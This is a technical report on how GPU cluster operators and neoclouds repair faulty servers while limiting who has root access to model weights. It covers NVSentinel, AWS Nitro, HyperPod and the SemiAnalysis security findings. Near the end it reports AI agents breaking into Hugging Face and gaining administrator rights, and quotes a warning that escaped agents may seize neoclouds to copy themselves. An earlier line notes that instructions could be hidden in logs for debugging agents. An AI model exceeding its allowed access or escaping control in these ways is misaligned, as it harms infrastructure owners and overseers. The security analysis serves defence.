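| Reboot | Cloud interface, management controller or a command on the server | Power control, or root | Remnants, until the power goes off | Yes |
| Run deep diagnostics | DCGM, then the field diagnostic | Service account for much of DCGM, root for the field diagnostic | No, if the server has been off | DCGM yes, field diagnostic in part |
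| Collect evidence for the manufacturer | NVIDIA's bug-report script | Root | Yes, if the script runs right after the fault | Yes |
| Swap the part | A technician | Physical access | No | No |
| Update the firmware | The manufacturer's tools | Root, or the management controller | No | Mostly |
| Test before return to service | DCGM, communication tests | Use of the GPUs and network | No | Yes |

NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* sets out when a GPU with bad memory qualifies for return. The GPU raises a failure flag if it needs to replace a ninth row in the same bank (a section of its memory), if a row it has already replaced fails again, or after 512 replacements in total. Staff can read this flag from outside the operating system, so they can learn without root that a GPU is probably beyond repair. NVIDIA also requires the field diagnostic to confirm the flag. Staff need root to run that test, but by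 then the tenant's job is no longer on the server.

Few repair steps therefore need root while the tenant's data is on the server. One GPU can be reset while other jobs use the remaining seven, but a large training job normally occupies all eight. Collecting evidence is harder to keep separate from the data, because NVIDIA's *RMA Process*, a 2023 guide for older cards, recommends running the bug-report script immediately after the fault, when the weights may still be in memory.

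### What NVSentinel does by itself

NVSentinel is NVIDIA's open-source software for running many of these steps without staff. It works with Kubernetes, a widely used system that decides which server runs which program. NVIDIA's *NVSentinel Overview* divides the work among separate modules:

1. Health monitors read DCGM's data, the system logs and maintenance notices from the cloud company.
2. The quarantine module stops new jobs from going to a faulty server. It has a circuit breaker, so that one widespread problem doesn't withdraw most of the cluster.
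3. The drainer ends the programs on the server. It can do this at once, wait for them to finish, or give them a time limit to save a checkpoint.
4. The remediation module writes an order for a GPU reset or a reboot.
5. A module called Janitor carries out the order. Once the health checks pass, the server returns to service.

A new installation performs only the first step until the operator switches on the others, which NVIDIA suggests doing as confidence in the system grows. This caution is understandable because the software is young. The project's code page, NVIDIA's *NVSentinel*, still described version 0.9 as experimental, although the current documentation is for version 1.30. NVIDIA's own clusters run the whole sequence by default.

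NVIDIA reports that NVSentinel runs on clusters of up to 1,100 servers and about 40,000 GPUs. That would be about 36 GPUs per server, which seems too many, so the 40,000 are probably the total across several clusters. The overview doesn't report how many repairs finish without a person, which would be the most useful number for judging whether staff need access. In two examples in NVIDIA's *Runbook*, a GPU reset took 80 seconds and a reboot took 42 minutes.

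What happens to the example server depends on the error code. NVIDIA's *NVSentinel Integration Guide* describes a file that assigns an action to each of 121 DCGM codes. For a double-bit memory error, the action is a GPU reset, so the first few errors probably wouldn't require a person. For faulty memory, the action is "contact support", which NVSentinel can't carry out itself. Unless the operator has connected another repair system, the server stays out of use until a person deals with it.

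NVSentinel also has an optional module, off by default too, that collects diagnostic logs so that staff don't have to log in to a failed server and search for them. According to NVIDIA's *Log Collection*, the module skips any fault that NVSentinel can't repair automatically, because the server stays available for someone to collect the logs by hand. Faulty memory is one such fault, so NVIDIA's design leaves an engineer to log in and collect the evidence the manufacturer needs.

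This looks like a software gap that an operator could close. NVIDIA's *Log Collection Job Failures* shows how staff can rerun a failed collection with one command from outside the server. An operator could start the same program when memory is faulty, so the engineer wouldn't need to log in as root.

### The repair software has root as well

NVSentinel needs much of the access that staff would otherwise use. According to NVIDIA's *Janitor*, the module resets a GPU by starting a privileged container on the server. A privileged container removes most of the separation that a container normally puts between a program and the rest of the machine, so the program inside can do nearly everything that root can. The log collector also runs in a privileged container, and it can start while the training program is still on the server.

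If the cluster consists of virtual machines, the container gets root only inside the virtual machine. But the training job runs there too, so the container can still access the weights.

A server can sometimes be rebooted without root access to it. On a rented cloud server, a program separate from Janitor holds the cloud credentials and sends the reboot request without logging in to the server. Amazon's published monitoring tools also request reboots without logging in. For bare-metal servers, NVIDIA's *Janitor Provider Configuration* describes a privileged container that runs the reboot command on the host. An operator could avoid this by connecting NVSentinel to the management controller instead.

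It matters who can change the software inside such containers, wherever they run. The bare-metal reboot, for example, has a setting for the container image, the package of software that the container runs. Anyone who can edit that setting can choose a program to run as root on every server that NVSentinel reboots. NVIDIA publishes signed build records for NVSentinel's own images, and operators can have the cluster check them. But the default reboot image is a general-purpose one from a public registry, so an operator would need to check it separately.

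The operator can at least give these powers to different people. An engineer on call at night has to be able to order a reset or a reboot, and neither reveals anything about the model. Changing the repair software is rarely urgent, so it can wait for a second person's approval. Then only the few people who maintain the software could reach the weights, rather than everyone who repairs servers. They need closer supervision than ordinary repair engineers, because a change by one of them can affect the whole cluster.

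Much of the monitoring can run without root. NVIDIA's *Debugging and Troubleshooting* mentions a service account that comes with DCGM and warns that some commands work only as root. An operator can use the limited account during training and keep the root commands for servers no longer in the job.

The same reasoning applies to AI agents that debug servers. Microsoft's agents on the SIGMA cluster found a bad server from sensor readings, and an agent with only those readings can't copy the weights. An agent with a root login could copy them. It would also read log messages written by the tenant's programs, where someone could hide instructions for it.

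### What diagnostic files reveal

Most faults leave small records of what went wrong. But some debugging methods copy whole regions of memory, and those copies are far more sensitive than the records.

| Output | What it contains | Could it expose the model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xid codes and DCGM counters | Type of fault, GPU, time, temperature, error counts | Hardly, apart from showing when and how hard the job ran |
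| NVIDIA's bug report | Kernel and driver logs, system settings | Unlikely to hold weights, but may include names or other stray text |
| Stack trace | The functions that a program was running | Hints about the model's design |
| Core dump | Memory of a crashed program | Yes, possibly including passwords and keys |
| Kernel crash dump | The operating system's memory, sometimes also that of programs | Possibly |
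| GPU memory image | Contents of the GPU's memory | Yes, the weights on that GPU |

When a GPU is returned, the manufacturer mainly wants logs and test results. NVIDIA's *Working with Xid Errors* recommends running the bug-report script as root and allowing up to an hour. A support page from the GPU cloud company Crusoe, *How To Capture NVIDIA Bug Report in CMK*, reproduces the script's warning that its output may contain personal information. NVIDIA also asks for details of the application involved in a fault, with links to its source code where possible. A lab with a secret model would presumably refuse to share that code, which could reveal more about the model than the logs do.

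Some of the files are hard to check before sending. NVIDIA lets staff save an encrypted debug log from a DCGM test, and the older field diagnostic writes a binary file for NVIDIA's engineers. Google Cloud's *Generate NVIDIA bug report for Blackwell GPUs* explains that on these newer GPUs, the bug report lacks important low-level data unless staff install extra tools. This data includes register values (small amounts of internal GPU state) and raw firmware output. These files probably contain no weights, but an operator can't easily confirm that by opening them.

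The size of a model's weights offers some protection against theft through diagnostic logs. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3 405B takes up about 810 GB. NVSentinel's default log store holds about 54 GB, so someone smuggling the model out through it would have to fill it 15 times. An alarm for unusually large reports would catch most attempts.

But a size limit does not prevent the theft of credentials. A core dump can include the key that a training program uses to open its checkpoint storage. The key may be only a few dozen bytes long, and it could give access to the complete model. The safest policy is to disable memory dumps on training servers, or to encrypt them so that only the team training the model can open them.

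### Wiping the server before anyone logs in

The order of the steps makes a big difference to what an engineer with root can see. A cautious operator could proceed like this:

1. A fixed program collects the counters and logs and sends them off the server.
2. The scheduler ends the job and cancels the server's access to checkpoint storage.
3. The management controller cuts the power, because a quick reboot can leave some data in memory.
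4. The server starts from a clean system, and software erases the disks or deletes their encryption keys.
5. An engineer logs in as root and runs the remaining tests.

At the last step, the engineer has full control of a machine that no longer holds any of the model. The GPU's memory loses its contents without power, so a technician can send the faulty part to NVIDIA without sending the weights. Disks keep their contents, so a broken one that nobody can erase must either have been encrypted from the start or be physically destroyed.

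The delay matters little if the operator has spare servers, even if a reboot takes 42 minutes, as in NVIDIA's example. Wiping can also destroy evidence, so the automatic collection has to come first. That order is not critical for the example server, because its GPU keeps a permanent record of replaced memory rows.

Even after the wipe, an engineer or technician could leave altered software, altered firmware or an extra device on the server, and it would still be there when the next job starts. The operator should therefore reinstall the system after the last person has logged out. Mission Control, NVIDIA's cluster management software, compares firmware versions with a reference file, which catches outdated firmware. Altered firmware could report the expected version number, so the operator should also check the firmware's digital signature.

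Rodriguez, in *HGX2 Field Diagnostics Tool*, describes an older NVIDIA server on which staff can start the field diagnostic from a USB stick, without logging in to the server's normal operating system. NVIDIA's *Break-Fix Architecture*, a design for cloud companies, is meant to automate the process from field diagnostics to the return of parts, with as little human work as possible.

### Faults that leave with the job

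Wiping a server works well for faults that stay in the hardware. A worn-out memory bank, a dead link or a GPU that has fallen off the bus will usually still be there the next day. Other faults disappear when the original job ends:

- **Hangs:** ending a stuck program also erases the evidence of where it got stuck. A program can record a stack trace first, as ByteRobust does.
- **Errors with particular data:** a GPU may make mistakes only with certain inputs, as some did at ByteDance.
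- **Heat and power problems:** a GPU may slow down only after hours of full load, or fail only when its power use changes suddenly.
- **Problems between servers:** some faults need many servers at once, like the overloaded storage on the South Korean cluster.

These faults are the best case for letting an engineer examine the live job, since a wiped server may pass every test. NVIDIA's older return process allows for faulty GPUs that pass the field diagnostic. The customer then has to describe the application that was running and explain how to reproduce the failure.

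Even here, the engineer often doesn't need the real weights, as the exact-match tests at Meta and ByteDance show. NVIDIA's DCGM includes a test that rapidly changes the GPU's power demand to expose unstable power supplies. A longer test on more servers, using an unimportant model of similar design, should reproduce many of the remaining faults, though it uses GPU time and can still miss a very rare error.

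If such tests find nothing, the operator can retire the server without learning the cause. That works when only a few servers have problems, but not when a bug affects every server. Someone may then have to debug the actual training job, which the team training the model can do within its own environment.

### A firmware rollout that stopped itself

Many hardware faults require new firmware on every server, and the people who remain have the most power at this step. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a firmware rollout across a large fleet of AI servers. After six days, the share of servers in one zone that rebooted uncleanly crossed a safety limit. The software froze the rollout and called an engineer at 1:14 a.m.

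The servers had been stuck for hours before the firmware update because of a hardware problem the team already knew about. The reboot had only made the problem visible, so the new firmware looked like the cause. The team changed the check to ignore servers that were already unhealthy, resumed the rollout and finished it nine days later.

The software was right to stop because it couldn't distinguish old damage from new. An engineer then had to judge whether it was safe to continue, which required the servers' health records from before the update and permission to change the rule and resume. Root on the affected servers could help with the investigation, but the decision doesn't depend on it. With the new rule in place, the same false alarm shouldn't need a person next time.

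Another of Vashishtha's examples involved no broken hardware. A firmware update lowered the power limit of each AI chip so that a full rack would stay within its power budget. A standard training test then ran 5% slower and failed its performance check. The firmware team had expected the slowdown and accepted it, but nobody had told the team responsible for the check. Going back to the earlier version took three days, a delay that more access to the servers wouldn't have prevented.

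The authority to release firmware is also sensitive, because firmware can run beneath the operating system and a release reaches every server within about two weeks. Vashishtha's team first moves test servers to the new version and back 20 times over four days. To limit the damage from mistakes, it then starts the release in a small zone and never updates two zones in the same region on the same day. These precautions would catch firmware that makes servers crash, but they could miss firmware that quietly copies data. An operator worried about theft would also want a second person to inspect and approve each release, which should add little delay to a process that already takes weeks.

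## Amazon's Nitro servers: GPU hosts that no one can log in to

A careful operator can wipe a faulty server before an engineer logs in as root. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, instead removed the login altogether with Nitro, a server design it introduced in 2017. AWS states that no system or person, including senior staff, can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of the machines that customers rent on it.

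AWS calls a rented machine an instance. Most instances are virtual machines, and the ones customers rent for large training jobs typically take up a whole eight-GPU server.

### How a reboot command reaches the host

Nitro uses separate hardware for much of the work that a host's operating system normally does. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes three parts. Nitro Cards, which are physically separate from the server's main processors, handle networking and storage. A security chip blocks unauthorized changes to the firmware. The hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines, is very small and has no shell or SSH, the usual tools for typing commands on a remote computer.

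Staff can still maintain a host, but only through a fixed set of commands. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains how a command travels:

1. EC2's control plane, the software that manages the rental service, sends the command to the Nitro Controller in the server.
2. The Controller checks that the sender has permission and that the command is valid.
3. It passes the instruction to the hypervisor over a private connection inside the server.
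4. The hypervisor carries out the instruction and returns the result.

A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, so the Controller starts, stops or resets it through a private connection to the server's management controller (BMC).

The Controller and the hypervisor never start a connection to an outside system. Even for routine measurements, the control plane has to poll the Controller regularly. If either part tried to start a connection, AWS would treat that as a bug or a break-in. This restriction makes it harder to smuggle data out through the host, but it doesn't stop data from leaving through the tenant's own instance.

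The protection depends on what the commands can do. AWS logs all of them and says that none gives access to customer data, but a future command that copied an instance's memory would expose that data. The people who write and approve Nitro's software therefore matter more to security than the engineers on call, just as the maintainers of NVIDIA's NVSentinel do.

### What NCC Group reviewed

In late 2022, AWS hired the British cybersecurity firm NCC Group to check the design. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes the work as an architecture review focused on specific security claims by AWS. Liguori, a senior AWS engineer, lists the seven claims that NCC Group affirmed in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. The right-hand column below adds what each claim would mean for repairs.

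| Claim about production hosts | Consequence for repairs |
| --- | --- |
| No AWS employee can log in to the host | Nobody can examine a faulty server in a root session |
| No administrative command can reach customer content on the host | Repair tools can't include a dump of the tenant's memory |
| No employee can read customer content on the instance's own storage or on encrypted network disks | Checkpoints stored there stay closed to repair staff |
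| No employee can read encrypted data on the network | Staff can measure this traffic but can't read it |
| Every administrative command requires authentication and authorization | AWS can let a person order reboots and nothing else |
| AWS logs every use of these commands | Investigators can see who did what to a server |
| Hosts run only tested and signed software, which an authorized service installs | An engineer can't copy a diagnostic program onto one host by hand |

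NCC Group found no gaps "as a matter of design". This is useful because a hidden administrator login would have been a gap. But a design review can't establish that every server in AWS's data centres matches the design, or that the software has no bugs. AWS also paid for the review and chose the claims NCC Group reviewed.

None of the seven claims mentions GPUs. AWS separately says that its operators have no way to access data that customers send to a GPU or another AI accelerator. This is plausible, since someone who can't run programs on the host has no obvious way to read the GPU's memory. The review also came out before AWS began renting out H100 servers in July 2023. NCC Group's *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (2023), the French edition of the report, is dated 11 April 2023.

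AWS has since added a stronger kind of evidence for one part of the system. The Nitro Isolation Engine, launched in 2026, comes with 330,000 lines of computer-checked proof. According to Wilson, the proof covers the separation between virtual machines, including the requirement that no information flow between them without authorization. This separation protects tenants from one another, but the proof doesn't address whether an AWS employee could get harmful software approved. For that, tenants have to rely on AWS's internal controls and its service terms, which include the limits on operator access.

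### The tenant's own administrators

Nitro prevents AWS's staff from accessing the weights, but the lab's own staff with root inside the instance can still access them. A lab that worries about its own employees needs a further restriction.

Since 2025, AWS instances have been able to prove cryptographically which software, drivers and start-up process they are running, a technique called attestation. A lab could use this to protect its weights by building a system image with no remote login and keeping the weights encrypted. Its key server would release the decryption key only to instances that prove they are running that image. The lab's engineers, like AWS's, could then replace a server but not log in to it.

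That would make software bugs harder to investigate, because engineers could no longer attach a debugger to a stuck training program. They would have to decide in advance which logs and stack traces the image sends out. Losing this access would matter less for hardware faults, as AWS's repair process for training clusters illustrates.

### A faulty GPU on a host that AWS can't enter

Suppose one GPU in a rented H100 server keeps getting memory errors. The GPU's driver runs inside the instance, so the error codes appear in the instance's log, where the tenant can read them. AWS can't log in to read it. AWS can see whatever the Nitro Controller measures, and it could in principle read NVIDIA's failure flag for bad memory, but it doesn't list which GPU readings it collects this way.

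Somebody therefore has to test the GPU from inside. AWS offers software for this in SageMaker HyperPod, its service for managing training clusters. AWS's *Deep health checks* describes the version for clusters that use Slurm, a common job scheduler. The tests can run when a server joins the cluster, or later at the tenant's request.

| Test | What it does | Typical duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware stress | Loads the processors, memory and disks, then counts the GPUs and other devices | 1–2 minutes |
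| GPU diagnostics | Runs the most thorough level of NVIDIA's DCGM tests, with extra memory tests | 45–90 minutes |
| Network loopback | Measures the speed and delay of the server's own network adapter | 2–5 minutes |
| Connectivity | Runs an all-reduce across at least two servers and measures its speed | 5–15 minutes |

The first three tests make up the instance stress check, which examines one server at a time.

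While HyperPod tests a server, it reserves the server in the scheduler so that no job can start on it. If a new server passes, it becomes available for work. If it fails, HyperPod replaces it and tests the replacement. In AWS's example of a failed connectivity test, the measured bandwidth was 30 and the minimum was 80. The only instruction in the error message is to replace the instance, so here too the server is replaced before the fault is diagnosed.

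A full set of tests takes between 53 and 112 minutes. Llama 3's training run had an unexpected interruption about every three hours. If each one had required a new server, and the job had waited for that server to pass the tests, the run would have spent between 22% and 38% of its time waiting.

Spare servers solve most of this problem. HyperPod lets an interrupted job restart on any other available server while the replacement is tested. At Llama 3's failure rate, fewer than one server on average would be in testing at a time, so a few tested spares would usually be enough.

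Two of HyperPod's rules could leave a tenant with a bad server. If a tenant requests a check on a server that is running a job, HyperPod waits until the job ends to run it. During a training run that lasts weeks, a slow server could therefore stay in use for a long time unless the tenant stops the job, as Amazon's Guard system does for serious slowdowns. If a requested check leads to a replacement, HyperPod doesn't run the deep tests on the new server unless the tenant has also switched on testing for new servers, so the tenant could receive another bad server without noticing.

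The tests also include no exact-match test like Meta's and ByteDance's, so a GPU that occasionally calculates wrong numbers could pass all four.

After the replacement, AWS has to deal with the faulty host. The seven claims apply to production hosts, and AWS doesn't explain whether a host that it has taken out of production for repair still has the same restrictions. This affects the secrecy of the weights only if some of the tenant's data is still on the machine.

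### How large tenants cope

Netflix trains and runs its own AI models, which have between 100 million and 70 billion parameters (Maknikar, *Netflix AI Platform*, 2026). The company is a long-standing AWS customer. Its data-processing jobs run across several AWS regions (InfoQ, *Netflix Moves toward Open Source Flink Autoscaler for 30,000+ Streaming Jobs*, 2026). Its GPU servers are very probably AWS instances too, in which case neither Netflix's engineers nor AWS's can log in to the hosts.

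Netflix expects failures and is building recovery into its own software. InfoQ's *Netflix Treats GPU Reliability as a Distributed Systems Problem* (2026) reports that the company is building a platform with several layers of health checks, automatic repair and fault-tolerant training software. Meta and ByteDance use the same methods on servers they control, which suggests that a tenant can do much of the detection and recovery from inside the instance.

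Modal, a company that rents GPUs from large clouds and runs other companies' programs on them, has published more detail. *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy* (Belotti and Chang, 2025) reports that Modal uses AWS, Google, Microsoft's Azure and Oracle, and has started more than four million instances in about two years. The results identify the four clouds only by letter, so readers can't tell whether AWS does better or worse than the others.

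Modal makes little attempt to repair anything. It could reset a single faulty GPU, but Belotti and Chang found that this added complexity and often didn't help. Instead, Modal's software marks the whole server as unhealthy, moves the work off it, and then either reinstalls it or returns it to the cloud company, which deals with the hardware.

Modal also tests new servers much less thoroughly than HyperPod can. Its customers want a GPU within minutes, and the deepest NVIDIA test takes about an hour. The cloud companies have already tested the hardware, so Modal runs only a few quick checks at the start. But a cloud company can't run deep tests on a server while a tenant is using it, so if Modal keeps a server for longer than a week, it runs its own tests every week, including one that puts the GPUs under heavy load.

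With this approach, Modal achieves what Belotti and Chang call "four nines" of GPU uptime, or 99.99%. This is less demanding than it sounds, because if a GPU fails once every 50,000 hours, as Epoch AI estimates, Modal can take five hours to replace each failed GPU and still reach that level.

The figure would also be less impressive for a large training job. If each of 10,000 GPUs works 99.99% of the time and they fail independently, all of them work at once only 37% of the time. That matters little to Modal, which mostly needs each GPU to work by itself. A training company could copy Modal's policy of discarding bad servers, but it would need to keep spares ready and do more testing beforehand.

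### Problems below the instance

The main objection to this way of working is that a tenant can't see enough. Two NVIDIA engineers, Hoffman and Smith (2026), made this case at a conference in March 2026. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* draws on their two years of managing GPUs rented from the largest cloud companies. They argue that these companies present their capacity as uniform when the hardware varies, and that "invisible" states in the layers beneath the instance cause difficulty.

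They add that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a failure every day. The number may be higher for training, since Epoch AI's estimate implies about five failures a day for a job of that size.

Modal's experience supports the objection. Its H100s on one cloud were 50% slower at generating images than those on two others. On another cloud, its H100s ran too hot for a few months in 2025. Some reached 94°C and delivered only about half their normal performance. Modal could measure the temperature from inside its instances, but it couldn't see why the cooling was inadequate or do anything about it.

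Root access to the host wouldn't have fixed the cooling either. In such a case, a tenant needs information from the cloud company, such as which servers share a cooling problem and when it will be fixed, and the freedom to move elsewhere. Modal keeps internal prices for each type of server and adds a penalty when a type proves unreliable, so that its software chooses others first.

A cloud company can share such information without giving anyone a login. NVIDIA says its DGX Cloud service collects readings from storage servers, network switches and GPU servers. These can show, for example, that storage is overloaded, which a tenant who sees only its own servers might mistake for a GPU problem. NVIDIA acknowledges that most health data is opaque to ordinary users, but it reports that hardware caused less than 1% downtime in training runs on 2,000 to 10,000 GPUs. NVIDIA may get more help from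 cloud companies than a start-up would, and the figure leaves out GPUs that were only slow. Still, it's hard to argue from these results that hidden layers make large-scale training impractical.

The objection is stronger when AWS itself can't find the cause. AWS admits that its engineers sometimes can't debug a subtle fault on the production server. If the customer asks, the engineers work with them to reproduce the fault on special Nitro hardware that allows debugging. AWS calls such cases rare and the process less convenient.

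The process could be very inconvenient for a training job. The customer has to supply a program that triggers the fault, and a lab with secret weights would first have to make a version without them. Some faults appear only when hundreds of servers exchange data at once. AWS doesn't say how many debugging servers it has, but keeping enough of them to reproduce such a fault would be expensive.

AWS has shown that a commercial cloud can rent out GPU servers for years without letting its staff log in to the hosts. The effect on repairs is unknown, because AWS's documentation for Nitro and HyperPod doesn't include failure rates, repair times or the number of faults that needed the debugging hardware. AWS might repair servers as fast as its competitors do, or it might keep more spares to make up for slower repairs.

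Even published figures could be hard to compare. Google Cloud's measure of the average time between interruptions, as Prabhudev and Ketkar describe it in *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*, counts only the interruptions that Google's systems can observe. A cloud company that can't look inside its customers' instances will miss some of the failures that stop their jobs. The most useful comparison would come from a tenant that ran the same training job on AWS and on a cloud where staff have host root.

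### Outages that people cause

An engineer who logs in to a server can also break it by mistake, for example by typing a command on the wrong machine or changing a setting without anyone else knowing. Google restricted manual access partly for this reason, in a programme called Zero Touch Prod. Every change to a live system must be made by automation, checked first by software, or made through an emergency procedure that leaves a record. Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) estimates that the programme could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages Google evaluated.

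The estimate covers Google's services in general, and GPU clusters could be different. It also counts only the benefit of restricting access and leaves out any outages that last longer because an engineer has to wait for approval or can't run an unusual command. But it shows that host access can harm reliability as well as security, so an operator can't assume that more access means less downtime.

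Limited commands may also suit the AI agents that are starting to do repairs. QCon AI's *Supercomputers and AI Agents for Self-Remediation at Azure High Performance Computing* (2026), the announcement of a talk planned for mid-December, says that a year ago each additional GPU cluster in Microsoft's cloud needed more people to follow written repair instructions. Now agents handle routine failures and pass harder cases to a person, and the human effort stays nearly constant as the number of clusters grows. The agents can choose only from a closed set of actions, so they can't copy the weights if none of those actions can read memory.

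Apple restricted staff access as tightly as AWS did when it built Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run AI models for its phones and computers. It gave its staff no remote shell on them, even during an outage.

The important difference between Google's design and these two is its emergency procedure, which lets an engineer step in when the automation fails. This is valuable if a bug has disabled thousands of servers. But a thief who steals that engineer's credentials could also get in, and may need only a few minutes to take the weights. The record of the access would help investigators, but the weights might already be gone by then.

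AWS has no emergency login, so it has to deliver every fix to a production host as tested and signed software. A slow release process would leave a known fault on thousands of servers. Vashishtha, who ran the firmware rollout that stopped automatically, argues that the release process now sets the limit on how much useful work an AI cluster can do. An operator that wants to abolish host logins should probably first measure how long it takes to get an urgent fix onto every server.

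## GPU neoclouds: who holds the root keys, and why

Amazon enforces its ban on host logins with hardware it designed. Neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out GPUs, mostly run standard servers with standard management controllers and network cards, so they must enforce their choice of who gets root with ordinary software and careful settings.

The best outside evidence on how well they do this comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. Its staff tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026 for ClusterMAX, its rating of GPU clouds. Nanos and colleagues published the security findings in August, before the ratings.

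### One key for every server

The testers looked only for weaknesses that were already public, some for more than three years, and still found many. The finding most relevant to repairs was a provider key that gave root access to every server in a cluster without a password. The cluster was not quite finished, and the provider blamed the rush for a missing network security setting. But it confirmed that the root key is part of how it configures the cluster.

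Such a key makes repairs easy because an engineer or a script can log in to whichever server fails, but anyone who steals the key can log in to any of those servers too. Nanos and colleagues don't report how many employees could use the key or whether it also opened other customers' clusters.

Other findings concern the layers around the host:

- Some providers left the network for the management controllers open to tenants, who could then see information about other customers.
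- At least one host had a BlueField network card in the mode that trusts the host's administrator, although the testers had checked only a handful of providers for this. The card runs its own operating system, so a change that one tenant makes to it can survive when the provider reinstalls the server for the next.
- One provider's monitoring system gave the testers a credential that could read the logs and measurements of every tenant.

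The monitoring flaw exposed data such as project names and GPU use, which are far less sensitive than model weights. But the flaw matters for repairs, because reading sensors is the main alternative to logging in. An operator that replaces root logins with shared monitoring still has to keep each customer's data separate.

These findings don't show how common each problem is, since Nanos and colleagues give no count for most of them. The providers also knew that SemiAnalysis would test the clusters they supplied, so ordinary customers may get worse ones. By publication, every provider had either confirmed its fixes in writing or had them verified by SemiAnalysis.

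### How repairs work when the tenant has root

Frontier labs avoid much of this by renting bare metal. According to Nanos and colleagues, the labs also insist on zero-trust policies and generally give the operator read-only access.

The article doesn't specify what the "read-only" accounts that labs allow can read. An account that can read every file could copy a whole checkpoint without changing anything on the server. A lab worried about theft should allow accounts to read only sensors and error logs, because that access isn't enough to take the weights.

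Suppose a GPU in a rented bare-metal server keeps getting memory errors. The work would divide roughly like this:

| Step | Who does it | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice the error codes | Tenant, and the operator if it can read the log | Read access to logs |
| Take the server out of the job | Tenant | Control of the scheduler |
| Reset the GPU and run NVIDIA's standard diagnostics | Tenant | Host root |
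| Send the results to the operator | Tenant | The tenant chooses which files to send |
| Erase the disks | Tenant, before handing the server back | Host root |
| Restart the server from a clean system | Operator | Management controller |
| Run the field diagnostic that NVIDIA usually requires for returns | Operator | Root on the clean server |
| Replace the GPU | Operator's technician | Physical access |

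Only the tenant lab's staff, not the operator's, need root while the model is on the server. The lab therefore has to employ people who can diagnose broken servers at any hour, and trust them with the weights. The number of people with root may not fall, but the lab can choose them, supervise them and revoke their access.

The handover can be slow because the operator can't fully check a fault on a server it can't log in to, and it may not want to replace an expensive server on the tenant's word. Microsoft's SIGMA cluster lost many hours when two teams checked the same fault one after the other, even though both worked for the same company. A lab and its operator would do well to agree beforehand which test results are enough for a replacement.

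With bare metal, the operator also keeps control of the management controller, and could use it to start a different operating system and read any unencrypted files on the disks. The lab therefore has to encrypt the disks and keep the keys to itself.

Start-ups with only a few engineers may not be able to do all this, and many rent a managed cluster, where the provider also runs the system software. ClusterMAX rates managed clusters, so its findings about root keys apply mainly to customers that rely on the provider's staff, and less to the largest labs.

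### Fast support and fewer logins

These customers want quick help from people and also want those people kept away from their data. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, published a list of criteria in November 2025, after interviews with more than 140 users of GPU clouds. On reliability, it asks for:

- passive checks that withdraw a server when, for example, a GPU disappears, a network link drops or the memory reports errors
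- light tests every hour or day on idle servers, and harder ones every week
- support at all hours, with a response within 15 minutes
- a reasonable uptime guarantee, such as 99.9% for servers and 99% for racks

The security criteria in that list cover outside audits, separation between tenants on the network, and up-to-date drivers and firmware, but not whether the provider's staff can log in to a customer's servers. By August 2026, SemiAnalysis had come closer to covering this. Nanos and colleagues consider it bad design if provider employees can get privileged access to a tenant's logs and dashboards without the tenant's permission.

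The uptime guarantee gives a provider little reason to keep root logins. At Epoch AI's rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, an eight-GPU server fails about every 6,250 hours, and 99.9% uptime allows about six hours of downtime for each failure. That is enough time to move the customer to a spare server and wipe the old one.

The 15-minute response time is harder to meet under strict access rules. An engineer can answer the customer, read the sensors and order a replacement in that time without logging in to the server. But if the customer wants someone to log in and investigate, an engineer who first needs approval may spend the 15 minutes waiting for it. A permanent root key is the easiest way to avoid the wait.

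*CoreWeave*, a review from the same round by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, reports that many experienced users find the company's security restrictions far too limiting. Many performance measurement tools are unavailable, as is the standard Linux system for running background services, so users keep those services running in terminal sessions instead. These restrictions govern what tenants can do on rented servers, and loosening them wouldn't require giving CoreWeave's staff more access. Some of these tools can also work without root. For example, SemiAnalysis's expectations for 2025 included letting users run NVIDIA's GPU profiler without it.

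### An unattended repair in 8 hours and 40 minutes

*ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 providers in September 2026. Nineteen earned a medal, down from 37 in the previous round, partly because SemiAnalysis raised its standards. Nebius joined CoreWeave in the top tier, Platinum, while Lambda stayed in Silver.

*Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave* (Scott, 2026), a news article about the ratings, reports that SemiAnalysis also injected a fault into a rack of NVIDIA GPUs at Nebius. The system flagged the fault instantly and restored the affected server in 8 hours and 40 minutes without human involvement. Other racks of the same type that SemiAnalysis tested needed manual intervention.

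This is good evidence that a neocloud can repair at least one kind of fault in a modern rack without a person. But this was only one fault in one rack, and "manual intervention" could mean anything from approving a restart to hours of work in a root session. The repair also wasn't especially fast. If a rack has 72 GPUs that fail at Epoch AI's rate, a 99% uptime guarantee would allow about seven hours per failure, assuming one broken server counts as downtime for the whole rack. The difference would hardly affect a training job with a spare server.

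SemiAnalysis had to inject faults because its tests are small. A full test needs at least four servers and takes a few days. Four eight-GPU servers would have only about a 7% chance of a natural failure in five days, so the testers would learn very little by waiting for one.

The ratings themselves are a weaker guide to reliability. Scott credits the fault test for Nebius's promotion, but in their summary, Nanos and colleagues emphasize the premium prices Nebius can charge. The assessment of CoreWeave is more specific, and Scott quotes the testers' verdict that the company's health checks "work as intended" and that its reliability is excellent.

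*ClusterMAX 3.0* opens its discussion of security with a warning from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted after the August findings. He expects that the next AI agents to escape their developers' control will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. The concern is plausible because agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Nanos and colleagues report that the agents gained administrator rights on several of its clusters. A key that opens every server would be valuable to such agents even if they did not want anyone's model weights.

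### What three providers document

CoreWeave, Lambda and Together AI, which also rents out GPU clusters, all publish descriptions of their health checks, but they disclose much less about their staff than about their software.

| | CoreWeave | Lambda's managed clusters | Together AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic checks | Tests on idle servers every hour, monitoring of busy ones from inside and outside the host | Checks on every server every few minutes, harder tests on idle GPUs | Continuous monitoring; harder tests when the tenant asks for them |
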